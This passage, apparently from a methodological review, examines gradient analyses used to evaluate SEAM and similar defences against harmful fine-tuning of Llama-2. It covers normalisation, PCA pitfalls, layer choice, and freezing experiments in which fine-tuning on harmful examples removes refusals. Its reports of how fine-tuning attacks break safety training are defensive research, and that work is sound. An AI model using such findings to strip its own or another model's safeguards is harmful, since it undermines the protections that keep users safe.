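Raw gradients are biased towards short answers. To correct this, He and colleagues scaled every gradient to length 1, as in *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training data by gradient similarity. An analysis in *LESS* showed that gradients get much shorter as answers get longer, because the loss is an average over tokens. If the gradients of L tokens have the same length and are perpendicular, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √L. An answer of 100 tokens then has a gradient one tenth as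 long as that of a single token. If only the first token has a sizeable gradient, the answer's gradient is one hundredth as long as that token's. Adding up the token losses instead of averaging them does not solve the problem, because long answers then tend to have larger gradients.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly, another public instruction dataset, by the squared length of their gradients in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Over 90% of the top 100 had exceptionally short answers. In a plot of raw gradients, examples like these would lie far from the rest and could determine the first principal components by themselves.

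Gradient length depends on how the developer aligned the model as well as on answer length, and the alignment method can change whether harmful or benign examples have the longer gradients. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradients of individual harmful and benign examples in two models before any user fine-tuning. One model had ordinary refusal training, and the other had the first stage of Antibody, which adds a penalty much like Booster's. In the ordinary model, the harmful gradients were large relative to the benign ones. In the Antibody model, the harmful gradients were shorter than the benign ones and shorter than the harmful gradients in the ordinary model.

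This can mislead anyone who compares plots of different models. Suppose a model's harmful and benign gradients both cluster around (4, 3). If a defence shrinks the harmful gradients to a fifth of their length without changing their direction, their cluster moves to (0.8, 0.6). The clusters are now 4 units apart, although they still point in the same direction. If Wang and colleagues plotted raw gradients, the wider separation in Booster's panel could have arisen this way.

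The remedy is to divide each batch gradient by its length before computing the components, and to report the lengths separately because the effect of a training step on the harmful loss depends on them. But when a gradient is close to zero, its direction is mostly noise, and normalising gives that noise the same weight as a clear signal. This problem is most likely to affect the refusal set.

The result also depends on whether the gradients are normalised before or after averaging. Scaling each example's gradient before averaging gives every example equal weight in the batch gradient, but real training does not do this. Scaling the batch gradient after averaging keeps the direction in which plain gradient descent would move the model, though one short answer may dominate that gradient.

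*LESS* also accounts for the difference between Adam's steps and the raw gradient. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), *LESS* first trains the model briefly with LoRA on a random sample so that Adam builds up its running averages of past gradients. It then compares the Adam update for each candidate training example with the raw gradient of the target example. This pairing is right for predicting how a step on benign data changes the harmful loss. For a plot of both groups, it is simpler to use raw gradients throughout, because using Adam updates for one group and raw gradients for the other would separate them merely by how the vectors were computed.

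### Components from dot products

Each gradient in the main SEAM figure contains 16,777,216 numbers. In 32-bit form that takes 67 MB, so 200 gradients take 13.4 GB, which fits in the memory of a good workstation. The textbook method of finding principal components uses a table of how each number in the gradient varies with every other. That table would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, too many to fit in memory.

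The table is unnecessary because 200 points can be described completely by their distances and angles, which follow from a 200 by 200 table of dot products. Let X be the table with one centred gradient in each row. The textbook method looks for the eigenvectors of XᵀX, the directions that this table stretches without turning. The table of dot products is K = XXᵀ. Suppose u is an eigenvector of K with length 1 and stretching factor λ:

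XXᵀu = λu.

Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu),

so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the huge table, with the same λ. Its length is √λ, and dividing by that gives the principal component v = Xᵀu / √λ. The coordinates of the 200 gradients along it are

Xv = XXᵀu / √λ = √λ u.

The plot therefore needs only λ and u, and nobody has to compute the component itself.

Centring can also be done on the small table. Subtracting the mean gradient from every gradient changes each dot product to

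K_centred[i, j] = K[i, j] − r[i] − r[j] + m,

where r[i] is the mean of row i and m the mean of the whole table. Take the three vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). The first has dot products of 25, 24 and 0 with the three, so its row mean is 16.33, and the mean of the whole table is 15.22. The formula gives 25 − 16.33 − 16.33 + 15.22, or about 7.56 after rounding. This is the squared distance from (3, 4) to the mean vector (3.67, 1.33), as it should be. For these three vectors PC1 accounts for 98.6% of the variation.

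The whole procedure is short:

```
for each batch i:
    loss = mean of -log p over the chosen answer tokens
    g[i] = gradient of loss for the chosen matrix, as one long list
    length[i] = sqrt(g[i] · g[i])
    g[i] = g[i] / length[i]

K[i,j] = g[i] · g[j]                      for all pairs
r[i]   = mean of row i of K
m      = mean of all entries of K
C[i,j] = K[i,j] - r[i] - r[j] + m

lambda, U = eigenvalues and eigenvectors of C, largest first
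coordinate[i,k] = sqrt(lambda[k]) * U[i,k]
share[k]        = lambda[k] / sum(lambda)
```

The model's weights must stay fixed, so the code computes gradients but never takes a training step. It should switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and clear the stored gradient after each batch. Many models run in 16-bit precision, but the dot products add up millions of small terms, so they should use at least 32 bits. The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so a plot may be mirrored when someone repeats the analysis.

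Adding the refusal and sensitive sets to the table changes the mean and the components, which moves the original points. The alternative is to compute the components from the harmful and benign gradients alone, then place the other sets in the same plane using their dot products with the original 200 gradients. This keeps the plot comparable with the published one.

The dot product of two gradients over the whole model is the sum of their dot products over the individual weight matrices. A researcher can therefore compute a table of dot products for each matrix and add the tables, as long as the normalisation comes after the addition. Storing the gradients is difficult because, for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, one full gradient takes about 27 GB and 200 take 5.4 TB. Processing one matrix at a time avoids holding them all in memory, but it requires either repeating the gradient computation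 or writing the gradients to disk.

Random projection is the usual way to make the gradients smaller. It replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of k numbers, each the sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs, as in *LESS*. Dividing by √k keeps the dot products about right on average, and for gradients of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular, the typical error is about 1/√k. With k = 8,192, a gradient shrinks to 33 kB and the error is about 0.011. This is accurate enough for a plot with clearly separate groups, but it may be too coarse for small cosine similarities, such as the 0.01 that He and colleagues report between harmful data and school mathematics problems. For one matrix and 200 batches, the exact calculation is practical, and projection only adds error. Projection becomes useful for whole-model gradients or for thousands of single examples. The random signs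 must be the same for every gradient, but the full table of signs would be far larger than the gradients, so the code should generate the signs in blocks from a fixed seed.

### Details to report

Another group can repeat the analysis only if the report gives:

- the exact model and checkpoint, since the first gradients may look harmless, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues
- the examples in each set, the author of the refusals, the prompt template, and any overlap with data that a defence trained on
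- the answer tokens in the loss, and whether the code adds or averages over them
- the batch size, the number of batches per group, and the random seed that assigned examples to batches
- the weight matrices and the numerical precision
- the stage at which any normalisation took place, with the distribution of gradient lengths in each group before it
- the gradients used to compute the components, and whether each model has its own components or all models share one set
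- the share of the variation along every component up to the last one plotted, including any that the plot leaves out
- the size and seed of any random projection.

It would help even more to publish the table of dot products from before normalisation and centring, with a label for each row. For 200 batches, the table has 40,000 entries and takes up 160 kB. Readers could use it to redo the normalisation, plot PC1, or check the angles between the original gradients, without the harmful data or a machine that can run the model.

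## Choosing the layer and the weight matrix

Each of Llama-2-7b-Chat's 32 layers has seven large weight matrices, and each of these 224 matrices gives its own table of dot products. Wang and colleagues used only the query matrix of layer 12 for their main figure. How well that figure represents the whole model depends on what the matrix does and why they chose it.

### The parts of a layer

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, then processes each token separately. The model represents each token by an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers. Attention multiplies the activation by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines the attention weight on the second token's value. The layer averages the values using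 these weights, and the output matrix converts the average into a change to the first token's activation. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices expand the activation to 11,008 numbers and the down matrix brings it back to 4,096. Before each part, the layer rescales the activation with a short list of normalisation weights.

| Part | Names in the code | Entries in each |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output matrices | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, o_proj | 16.8 million |
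| MLP matrices | gate_proj, up_proj, down_proj | 45.1 million |
| Normalisation weights | input_layernorm, post_attention_layernorm | 4,096 |

The query matrix holds about a twelfth of a layer's parameters, compared with two thirds for the MLP. It affects only where the model attends, so its gradient measures how changes in attention would affect the loss. Harmful and benign gradients could overlap in the query matrix and still differ in the value or MLP matrices, which determine what the layer does with the information.

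### Gradient length as a sign of importance

Wang and colleagues took the long gradients in the middle layers as a sign that those layers matter for harmful fine-tuning. They don't report the gradients' lengths or the data they used to measure them.

For a single step of plain gradient descent, the reasoning is sound. The fall in the loss is approximately

h (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + …),

with one term for each weight matrix. If one matrix has a gradient of length 3 and another a gradient of length 1, the matrix with the longer gradient contributes nine times as much. Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, used this argument to decide which layers to train when memory is short. Their method picks layers with longer gradients more often. On six arithmetic benchmarks, it brought Llama-2-7B to an average accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 56.6% for a method that picks layers uniformly at random.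 So gradient length does carry some information about where training pays off. However, the ranking of the layers changed with the task and during training. In TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, layer 20 had consistently long gradients on commonsense questions but was less prominent on arithmetic.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, had already applied the idea to safety. They started from Vaccine, a defence that perturbs the activations at every layer during safety training so that the model learns to withstand the shifts that harmful fine-tuning causes. After an attack, the harmful score (lower is safer) was 14.60% when they perturbed only about the first 20 layers and 23.75% when they perturbed all 32. The gradients on harmful data were also small in the last ten layers, so they used gradient length to choose which layers to perturb. This supports the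 rule to some extent, but they measured gradients with respect to the activations, not the weights. Their result also only separates the last ten layers from the first 20, so it is no reason to prefer the middle layers to the early ones.

Gradient length has several faults as a measure of importance, one of which is that it grows with the size of the matrix. If gradient entries are typically the same size, the gradient of an MLP matrix is 1.6 times as long as that of a query matrix, which is in turn 64 times as long as that of a list of normalisation weights. Tian and colleagues correct for this by dividing the length by the square root of the number of parameters. The correction matters when comparing a query matrix with an MLP matrix, but not when comparing query matrices across layers, which are all the same size.

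Layers also differ in gradient length for reasons unrelated to harm. For a matrix W that turns an activation x into Wx, the gradient is a sum over tokens of δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, so its length depends on the sizes of both x and δ. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) warns that ranking all parameters together favours layers whose gradients are naturally large, so it rescales the scores within each layer. If the middle layers of Llama-2 have long gradients on Alpaca as well as on BeaverTails, that length is not evidence that they play a special role in harmful fine-tuning.

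A more basic problem is that the length depends on how the model is written down. Suppose a programmer stores a matrix V and has the model use W = cV. The model's answers do not change, but by the chain rule

∂L/∂V = c ∂L/∂W,

so the gradient for V is c times as long as the gradient for W. Llama-2 allows the same trick without any new code. Doubling a layer's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged, because each score is the product of a query and a key. The query gradient is now half as long and the key gradient twice as long. Such a change could move layer 12 up or down the ranking, although the model would refuse exactly the same requests. The plot itself would keep its shape, since every query gradient in the layer shrinks by the same factor.

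A common alternative is to divide the length of the gradient by the length of the weights, as in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022). This makes the dependence on scale worse. If W = cV, replacing W with V multiplies the gradient by c and divides the weights by c, so the ratio changes by a factor of c². The ratio of harmful to benign gradient length in the same matrix is safer because c cancels.

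The optimiser also affects which matrix lowers the loss most. In most of their attacks, Wang and colleagues used AdamW, whose first step moves every parameter with a non-zero slope by about the learning rate h. All 32 query matrices then move about the same distance, however long their gradients are, and the loss falls by about h times the sum of the absolute slopes. Suppose matrix A has slopes (3, 0, 0, 0) and matrix B has slopes (1, 1, 1, 1), giving gradient lengths of 3 and 2. Updating A lowers the loss by 9h under plain gradient descent but only 3h under AdamW, while updating B lowers it by 4h under either. B therefore lowers the loss more than A under AdamW, even though its gradient is shorter.

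An attacker who uses LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. At the rank of 8 that Wang and colleagues used, B and A have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so the first gradient for A is zero and the first gradient for B is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for W. GAᵀ can be short even when G is long. *Aletheia* (2026) nevertheless uses the lengths of the ordinary gradients, measured on five batches, to decide which layers receive LoRA matrices. The choice of matrices can affect the damage. When Wang and colleagues extended LoRA from the query and value matrices to all seven, the SEAM model's zero-shot score was 45.3% instead of 48.6% after one attack, and 43.6% instead of 47.7% after another.

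Direct tests of such rules give mixed results. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, using the ratio of gradient length to weight length worked best among methods that need only one training run, but tuning each block of layers in turn and checking the results on held-out data worked better. *GEM* (2025) reports that such a ratio works better when combined with a measure of how concentrated the gradient is within the layer. The most complete test is in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), which compares all 35 ways of choosing three of an image classifier's seven groups of layers to retrain. The three groups with the longest gradients on misclassified images ranked 11th, and a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The group with the longest gradient was a good choice on its own but not the best, and retraining the groups with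 short gradients could do real damage.

### The layer-14 plots and the freezing experiment

Wang and colleagues also looked beyond the one matrix. Their appendix plots of layer 14 in the SEAM model are a useful check because the cosine loss covers all the parameters together, so the overall cosine could be strongly negative while the gradients in some matrices still agreed. They report that the gradients oppose each other in all four groups of parameters, at least in the plotted plane.

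However, the check covers little of the model's depth, because layer 14 is only two layers above layer 12 and the appendix has no plots for early or late layers. The appendix text also discusses only the SEAM model, so the paper describes the undefended model's gradients as inseparable for only one query matrix.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze layers 10 to 20, which they say are often regarded as critical, and fine-tuned the rest on harmful data. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary attack.

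| Learning rate | Undefended harmfulness, all layers trained | Undefended harmfulness, 10–20 frozen | SEAM zero-shot, all layers trained | SEAM zero-shot, 10–20 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| 5e-5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| 8e-5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 39.3 | 42.5 |
| 1e-4 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 25.8 | 37.3 |
| 2e-4 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 26.6 | 25.4 |

The undefended model has the same harmfulness and zero-shot scores in both experiments at all five learning rates. The scores for the ordinary attack are averages over 20 runs with standard deviations of up to 6.5 points, so ten exact matches are almost impossible by chance. Wang and colleagues most likely reused the ordinary attack's scores. The same ten numbers also appear in a test where SEAM trained on a different benign dataset. Reusing them there is legitimate because the undefended model does not depend on SEAM's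 training data.

Wang and colleagues suggest that harmfulness stays low in the freezing experiment because training the other layers is less effective for harmful fine-tuning. Checking this requires attacking the undefended model with layers 10 to 20 frozen. If the printed scores were reused from another run, that result is missing. If they do come from such an attack, they show that freezing made no difference, so the attack works without training those layers. Either way, the experiment does not support the claim that the middle layers matter most.

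The SEAM scores show that freezing reduced the damage to general ability, most clearly at a learning rate of 1e-4. This could be because layers 10 to 20 are special, or because the attacker could train only 21 layers instead of 32. Freezing a different set of 11 layers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Where refusals depend on the weights

Some evidence does favour the middle layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scales the weights of one layer at a time up or down and counts refusals. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the largest effect, with refusals falling sharply when its weights were scaled down and rising sharply when they were scaled up. The most sensitive layer was also the 13th in Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5. The 13th layer of the Llama models is at about the depth that Wang and colleagues chose. It was also useful for finding risky benign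 data. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on 1,000 Alpaca examples selected by their activations at the 13th layer did more damage than fine-tuning it on examples selected at other layers between the 11th and the 31st.

Scaling is better evidence than gradient length because it tests how changing the weights affects refusals. It also shows the direction of the effect, so *SLDR* (2026) can distinguish layers that raise refusals when strengthened from layers that lower them. Gradient length cannot make this distinction because it is never negative.

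Other results point to different layers, or to all of them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the middle layers were stable under fine-tuning while the final ones were highly sensitive. Yet training only middle layers beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on school mathematics problems, so the layers most sensitive to fine-tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train.

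Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient of a single refusal example with the average gradient over a set of refusals. For each layer, they scored the overlap between the two gradients' main directions from 0 to 1. The overlap was high in every layer and highest in the deepest ones, which suggests that different refusal examples push the model in similar directions throughout. The result does not show whether harmful and benign gradients agree, because both gradients come from refusals and because reversing a gradient's sign leaves the score unchanged. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* similarly reports that gradients on safe answers vary mainly along a few directions in the MLP matrices of every layer.

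A layer may also be too large a unit. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. One layer of Llama-2-7b also contains about 3% of the model's weights, but averaging over a whole layer can hide a small group of weights that refusals depend on.

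Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the middle layers most directly, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples with some layers frozen, then repeated the attack with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the undefended model in the SEAM figure, they froze layers 6 to 14, which an earlier study had identified as its safety layers. This range includes layers 12 and 14, which all the SEAM plots come from. The table gives ranges over three runs. The researchers counted refusals by matching typical phrases and used a separate classifier to judge whether answers were unsafe.

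| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 99–100% | 0% |
| All layers trained | 1–13% | 63–97% |
| Layers 6–14 frozen | 0–10% | 81–90% |
| Nine other layers frozen | 5–14% | 81–86% |

The attack worked about as well when it left layers 6 to 14 unchanged as when it changed them. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusals without changing the layer-12 query matrix or anything else in those layers.

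Lee and colleagues also investigated which layers the attack damages. They ran the original and the attacked model on the same text and replaced the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 15. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. Refusals again fell to 0–1%, but now returned only when they replaced the activations at layer 27 or 28. Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusals to 0–3%, and training only the top four reduced them to 0–1%. In OLMo-2-13B, training the bottom four layers reduced refusals to 1–3%, but training the top four left them at 57–69%.

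These results are compatible with the scaling experiments. A model's refusals can depend heavily on a middle layer, and training can still remove them by changing other layers.

The choice of which layers to freeze did matter when the attack was weak. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its refusals after training on ten harmful examples but lost them after 25. Across four models attacked with few harmful examples, freezing the lower layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Even at 100 examples, freezing the lower layers reduced the share of unsafe answers in all six models tested, partly because the models gave more answers that were neither clear refusals nor unsafe, many of which contained legal or ethical warnings. Benign fine-tuning usually does less damage than training on 100 harmful examples, so it may resemble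 the weaker attacks. If so, the choice of layers could matter more for benign fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues did not run these freezing tests on purely benign data.

### Choosing and testing a matrix

Researchers should choose the layer and matrix before looking at any plots, and record the reason. With 224 matrices and three ways of pairing the first three principal components, there are 672 possible plots for one model. Even if the harmful and benign gradients overlapped in only 5% of them, researchers could choose from more than 30 plots that show overlap. A choice based on an earlier scaling study would be easier to defend than one based on gradient length, though it would still need testing on the model being studied.

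They should then repeat the comparison for all seven matrices and the normalisation weights in every layer. Storing or recomputing the gradients takes some effort, but the tables for 200 batches occupy only about 36 MB for the 224 matrices. A chart with one value per matrix, such as the cosine similarity between the average harmful and average benign gradient, would show whether the chosen matrix is typical. If harmful and benign gradients point in similar directions in layer 12 but in opposite directions in layer 30, the plot of layer 12 alone is misleading.

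For each matrix, the report should give the harmful gradient's length divided separately by the square root of the number of parameters, the length of the weights, and the benign gradient's length. The last ratio is the most useful for judging whether a layer responds especially strongly to harmful data. For attacks that use Adam, the report should also give the sum of the absolute values of each gradient's entries.

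None of these numbers shows that fine-tuning must change the chosen part to damage safety. Freezing that part tests whether the damage can happen without changing it, and training it alone tests whether changing it is enough. Each run needs a control that freezes or trains the same number of parameters elsewhere. One layer's query matrix holds only 0.25% of Llama-2-7b's parameters, so freezing it will probably have little effect even if it matters, and a whole layer or group of layers makes a better test. The best learning rate may differ when only a small part is trainable, so the researcher should tune it equally carefully for the chosen part and the control.

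If the aim is to explain damage from benign fine-tuning, the runs should use benign data. They should also cover several dataset sizes, since Lee and colleagues got opposite results with 10 and 25 harmful examples. Training each layer of Llama-2-7b separately takes 32 short runs per random seed, which is enough to rank the chosen layer against all the others, as *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* did for its image classifier.

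## Reading distances and angles in the plot

A plot of principal components can mislead even when the code is correct and the matrix is well chosen. It shows only two or three directions in which the gradients vary, and it usually shows positions relative to the average gradient instead of zero. Wang and colleagues concluded from such plots that harmful and benign gradients "appear inseparable" in the undefended model and point in opposing directions in the SEAM model. The first conclusion depends on distances in the plotted plane, and the second depends on angles.

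### Leaving out PC1

Suppose the gradients vary along three perpendicular axes. The harmful gradients have mean (5, 0, 0), the benign ones have mean (−5, 0, 0), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. The variance is 25 + 1 = 26 along the first axis and 1 along each of the other two, so PC1 follows the first axis and accounts for 93% of the variation. A cut at zero on PC1 puts fewer than one gradient in a million on the wrong side. A plot of PC2 against PC3 shows one round cloud with the two colours mixed, because both groups have the same mean and spread on those axes.

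Whenever PC1 separates two groups this well, the later components must show them overlapping. To see why, give each harmful batch the label +1 and each benign batch the label −1, and let r_k be the correlation between the labels and the coordinates on component k. Coordinates on different components are uncorrelated, so each component accounts for a separate part of the variation in the labels, and the parts cannot add up to more than the whole:

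r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + … ≤ 1.

If the group means lie at a and −a on a component and each group has standard deviation s, then r² = a²/(a² + s²). In the example, PC1 has r² = 25/26, or 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for all the other components together. Even if PC2 and PC3 accounted for all of that 0.04, the group means in their plane would be only 0.4 standard deviations apart. For bell-shaped groups, the best straight line between them would put 42% of the points on the wrong side.

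Wang and colleagues found that the groups differ along PC1 in the undefended model too, so "inseparable" may describe the plotted plane, but it does not describe the gradients as a whole.

The same rule affects the comparison between models. The groups separate visibly in the SEAM panel, so PC1 cannot account for nearly all of the variation in the labels there. If PC1 accounted for half, the plotted plane could account for up to the other half. SEAM may therefore have moved part of an existing difference from PC1 into the plane instead of creating a new one. The PC1 coordinates would help settle this, but the paper does not give them.

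PC1 might separate the groups mainly by the length of their gradients. Leaving it out would then remove a difference unrelated to direction, which would favour the authors' reading. The axes in the main figure run to about ±500 for the undefended model and ±2,000 or more for SEAM, whereas a gradient scaled to length 1 could not have a centred coordinate beyond ±2. The plots therefore appear to use gradients at their original lengths, which makes this explanation a serious possibility.

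Correlating PC1 with the length of each vector, then repeating the analysis with every vector scaled to length 1, would show whether PC1 mostly measures length. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) did this for a language model's activations. It used the first two components only for display and computed no clustering statistic from them.

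### Variance and relevance

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, but a direction with little variance can still matter. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives an example from data on how the parts of a model respond to different tokens. The first six components account for 99.2% of the variance, and from PC3 onwards each accounts for a similarly small share, so there is no obvious reason to plot PC3 and leave out the next three. In a plot of the first three components, a distinct group of spacing tokens merges into the main body of points. A streak of number tokens shows up only in PC5.

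The omitted variation can also be much larger. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which examines how language models represent sums, the first two components account for only 18% of the variation. Their plot shows coarse clusters of digits but does not show a finer structure related to carrying, which non-linear methods recover. Nobody outside the project knows how much of the variation PC2 and PC3 together hold in the SEAM figure. It could be 30% or 1%.

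A low-variance direction can also affect what a model does. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two principal components of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. By analogy, the part of the gradient that weakens refusals may lie outside the first three components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites benchmarks in which principal components did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts in a model's activations and at steering its behaviour.

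A visible separation is also hard to interpret. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a toy model on data from five independent processes and looked for the plane that showed each process best. The best planes differed, but each also separated the data by at least one other process. The plane of PC3 and PC4 clearly showed three processes at once. Harmful and benign batches could likewise separate along a component that mainly reflects topic or answer length. Researchers need to compare a component with a known reference direction to tell what it represents.

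A projection that describes one dataset well may also fail on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained models on bracket-matching languages and code completion, then simplified their internal representations by methods such as dimension reduction. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on new ones. Similarly, a plane computed from BeaverTails and Alpaca may reveal little about fine-tuning on dialogue summaries.

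Projection can also create structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a path made of independent random steps in a space with many dimensions. They proved that, for a long walk, component k accounts for a share

6 / (π²k²)

of the variation, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. Plotted on any two components, the path forms a smooth looping figure called a Lissajous curve, although every step is random. They confirmed this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

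Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between two points on the path depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them. Long random walks therefore all have nearly the same distances between their points, and because the plot depends only on those distances, they all look nearly the same when plotted. Someone who recorded a model's weights at each step of fine-tuning could see a smooth curve and mistake it for a meaningful path.

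The gradients in the SEAM figure all come from fixed weights and have no natural order, so this result does not apply to them directly. Independent random points, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also cover, are a closer comparison. For 200 such points, each component accounts for a nearly equal share of the variance, about 0.5%. The first few shares are always slightly larger because the method sorts the components by size. If PC2 and PC3 had shares close to those of PC4, PC5 and PC6, their plane would be an almost arbitrary choice.

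Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also note that when a random walk has a steady drift, PC1 picks out the drift and the remaining components look like those of a walk without one. Anyone who discarded PC1 would conclude that the path had no overall direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the PCA variances from training two image classifiers resembled those of a random walk with drift.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists this among known pitfalls and describes a useful check, which is to see whether a model that relies on only a few components still performs nearly as well as the original. The equivalent for gradients would be to compute the dot product between harmful and benign gradients from the plotted components alone and compare it with the full dot product. If the two differ greatly, the plane leaves out most of what determines how a benign step affects the harmful loss.

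### Centring and angles

Subtracting the mean can greatly change the angle between gradients. For example, a harmful gradient (10, 1) and a benign gradient (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and an angle of about 11 degrees between them, so a small step on the benign example also lowers the harmful loss. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Other pairs of gradients give the same centred points.

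| Harmful gradient | Benign gradient | Cosine similarity | Harmful loss after a small benign step | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | falls | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | stays about the same | −1 |
| (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | −0.98 | rises | −1 |

The three cases have opposite implications for safety and identical centred plots.

The average gradients of two groups always behave this way. Let a be the mean of the harmful gradients and b the mean of the benign ones. With equal group sizes, the overall mean is m = (a + b)/2, and so

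a − m = (a − b)/2

b − m = −(a − b)/2.

After centring on the overall mean, the harmful and benign group means point in opposite directions. If a and b are the original harmful and benign means, and a fraction q of the gradients is harmful, the centred means are (1 − q)(a − b) and −q(a − b). Unequal group sizes therefore change only their lengths. Projecting onto a plane keeps them opposite, because the projection of −v is the negative of the projection of v. The centred means therefore lie 180 degrees apart in every plane, unless they coincide there.

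*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves a version for any number of groups. If K centred means have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is exactly

−1 / (K − 1),

whatever the data. This gives −1 for two groups and −0.5, or 120 degrees, for three. Adding a refusal set to the comparison would therefore change the typical angle even if the harmful and benign gradients stayed the same. The paper calls the result "an accounting identity", and its authors withdraw evidence from their own earlier report that rested on such a cosine.

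Angles between single batches vary more, but they follow the same pattern when the groups are well separated. If every point lies within 0.7 times the distance from the centre of the plot to its own group's mean, measured from that mean, every harmful point makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with every benign point. An angle above 90 degrees in a centred plot is therefore mostly another way of describing separation.

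For other kinds of vectors, centring is often sensible. *The False Resonance* (2026) examines a model that represents the emotion in recorded speech as a vector. Random pairs of recordings had cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.98, too narrow a range to distinguish similar emotions from different ones, so the researchers subtracted the mean. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in a language model's activations from 0.362 to 0.002. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses centring to reduce the influence of large clusters and make relations between individual concepts easier to see.

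In those studies the shared mean is a nuisance. With gradients, however, zero has a definite meaning because a zero gradient leaves the model unchanged. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the whole gradient, including any part that harmful and benign gradients share. Centring removes this shared part, which the proposed explanation for damage from benign fine-tuning depends on.

### The angles in SEAM's appendix

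In their appendix, Wang and colleagues report that the angle between the projected harmful and benign gradients of the SEAM model always exceeded 90 degrees, "confirming that their gradient directions are opposed". If they subtracted the mean before measuring the angles, the result shows only that the groups are separate in the plotted plane. They do not specify whether they did this, or whether the angles are between group averages or single batches. The instructions they published with their code do not cover the plots.

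Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean by default, so the angles in the plot are probably centred. However, the axis labels in the appendix panel for the Booster model's query matrix are evidence against this. They run from −250 to 0 on one axis and from −150 to 0 on the other. Centred coordinates average zero on every axis, so these ranges would fit only if most of the points lay close to zero and a few lay far out on the negative side. Alternatively, the researchers may not have centred the data, or may have subtracted a mean taken over several models. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

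Angles measured in the plotted plane can mislead even when the gradients are not centred. In the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), the two gradients differ only along the second axis, so PC1 follows that axis. Projecting the original gradients onto PC1 gives 1 and −1, which still look opposed because PC1 leaves out the direction the gradients share. An angle in the plane describes the full gradients only if the plane contains most of their length, so the cosine in the full gradient space is the better measurement.

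The figure also shows only PC2 and PC3, whereas strong opposition between harmful and benign gradients should appear mainly along PC1. Suppose all the gradients have length 1 and the average cosine between harmful and benign gradients is −c. The squared distance between the group means is then at least 4c, so the difference between the groups contributes at least c to the variance, and the total variance cannot exceed 1. With a cosine of −0.96, the difference between the groups would account for at least 96% of the variance, so PC1 would capture almost all of it.

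The training curve of SEAM's cosine loss avoids all of these problems because it involves no centring, projection or choice of components. The curve is reasonably good evidence that SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other, at least on its own training data. The angles in the appendix add little to that evidence.

### Separating 200 points in millions of dimensions

A researcher worried about the missing components might instead look for a separation in all 16.8 million dimensions of the query matrix. A perfect one almost certainly exists, whether or not harm has anything to do with it. To separate 200 gradients, it is enough to find a direction w that satisfies

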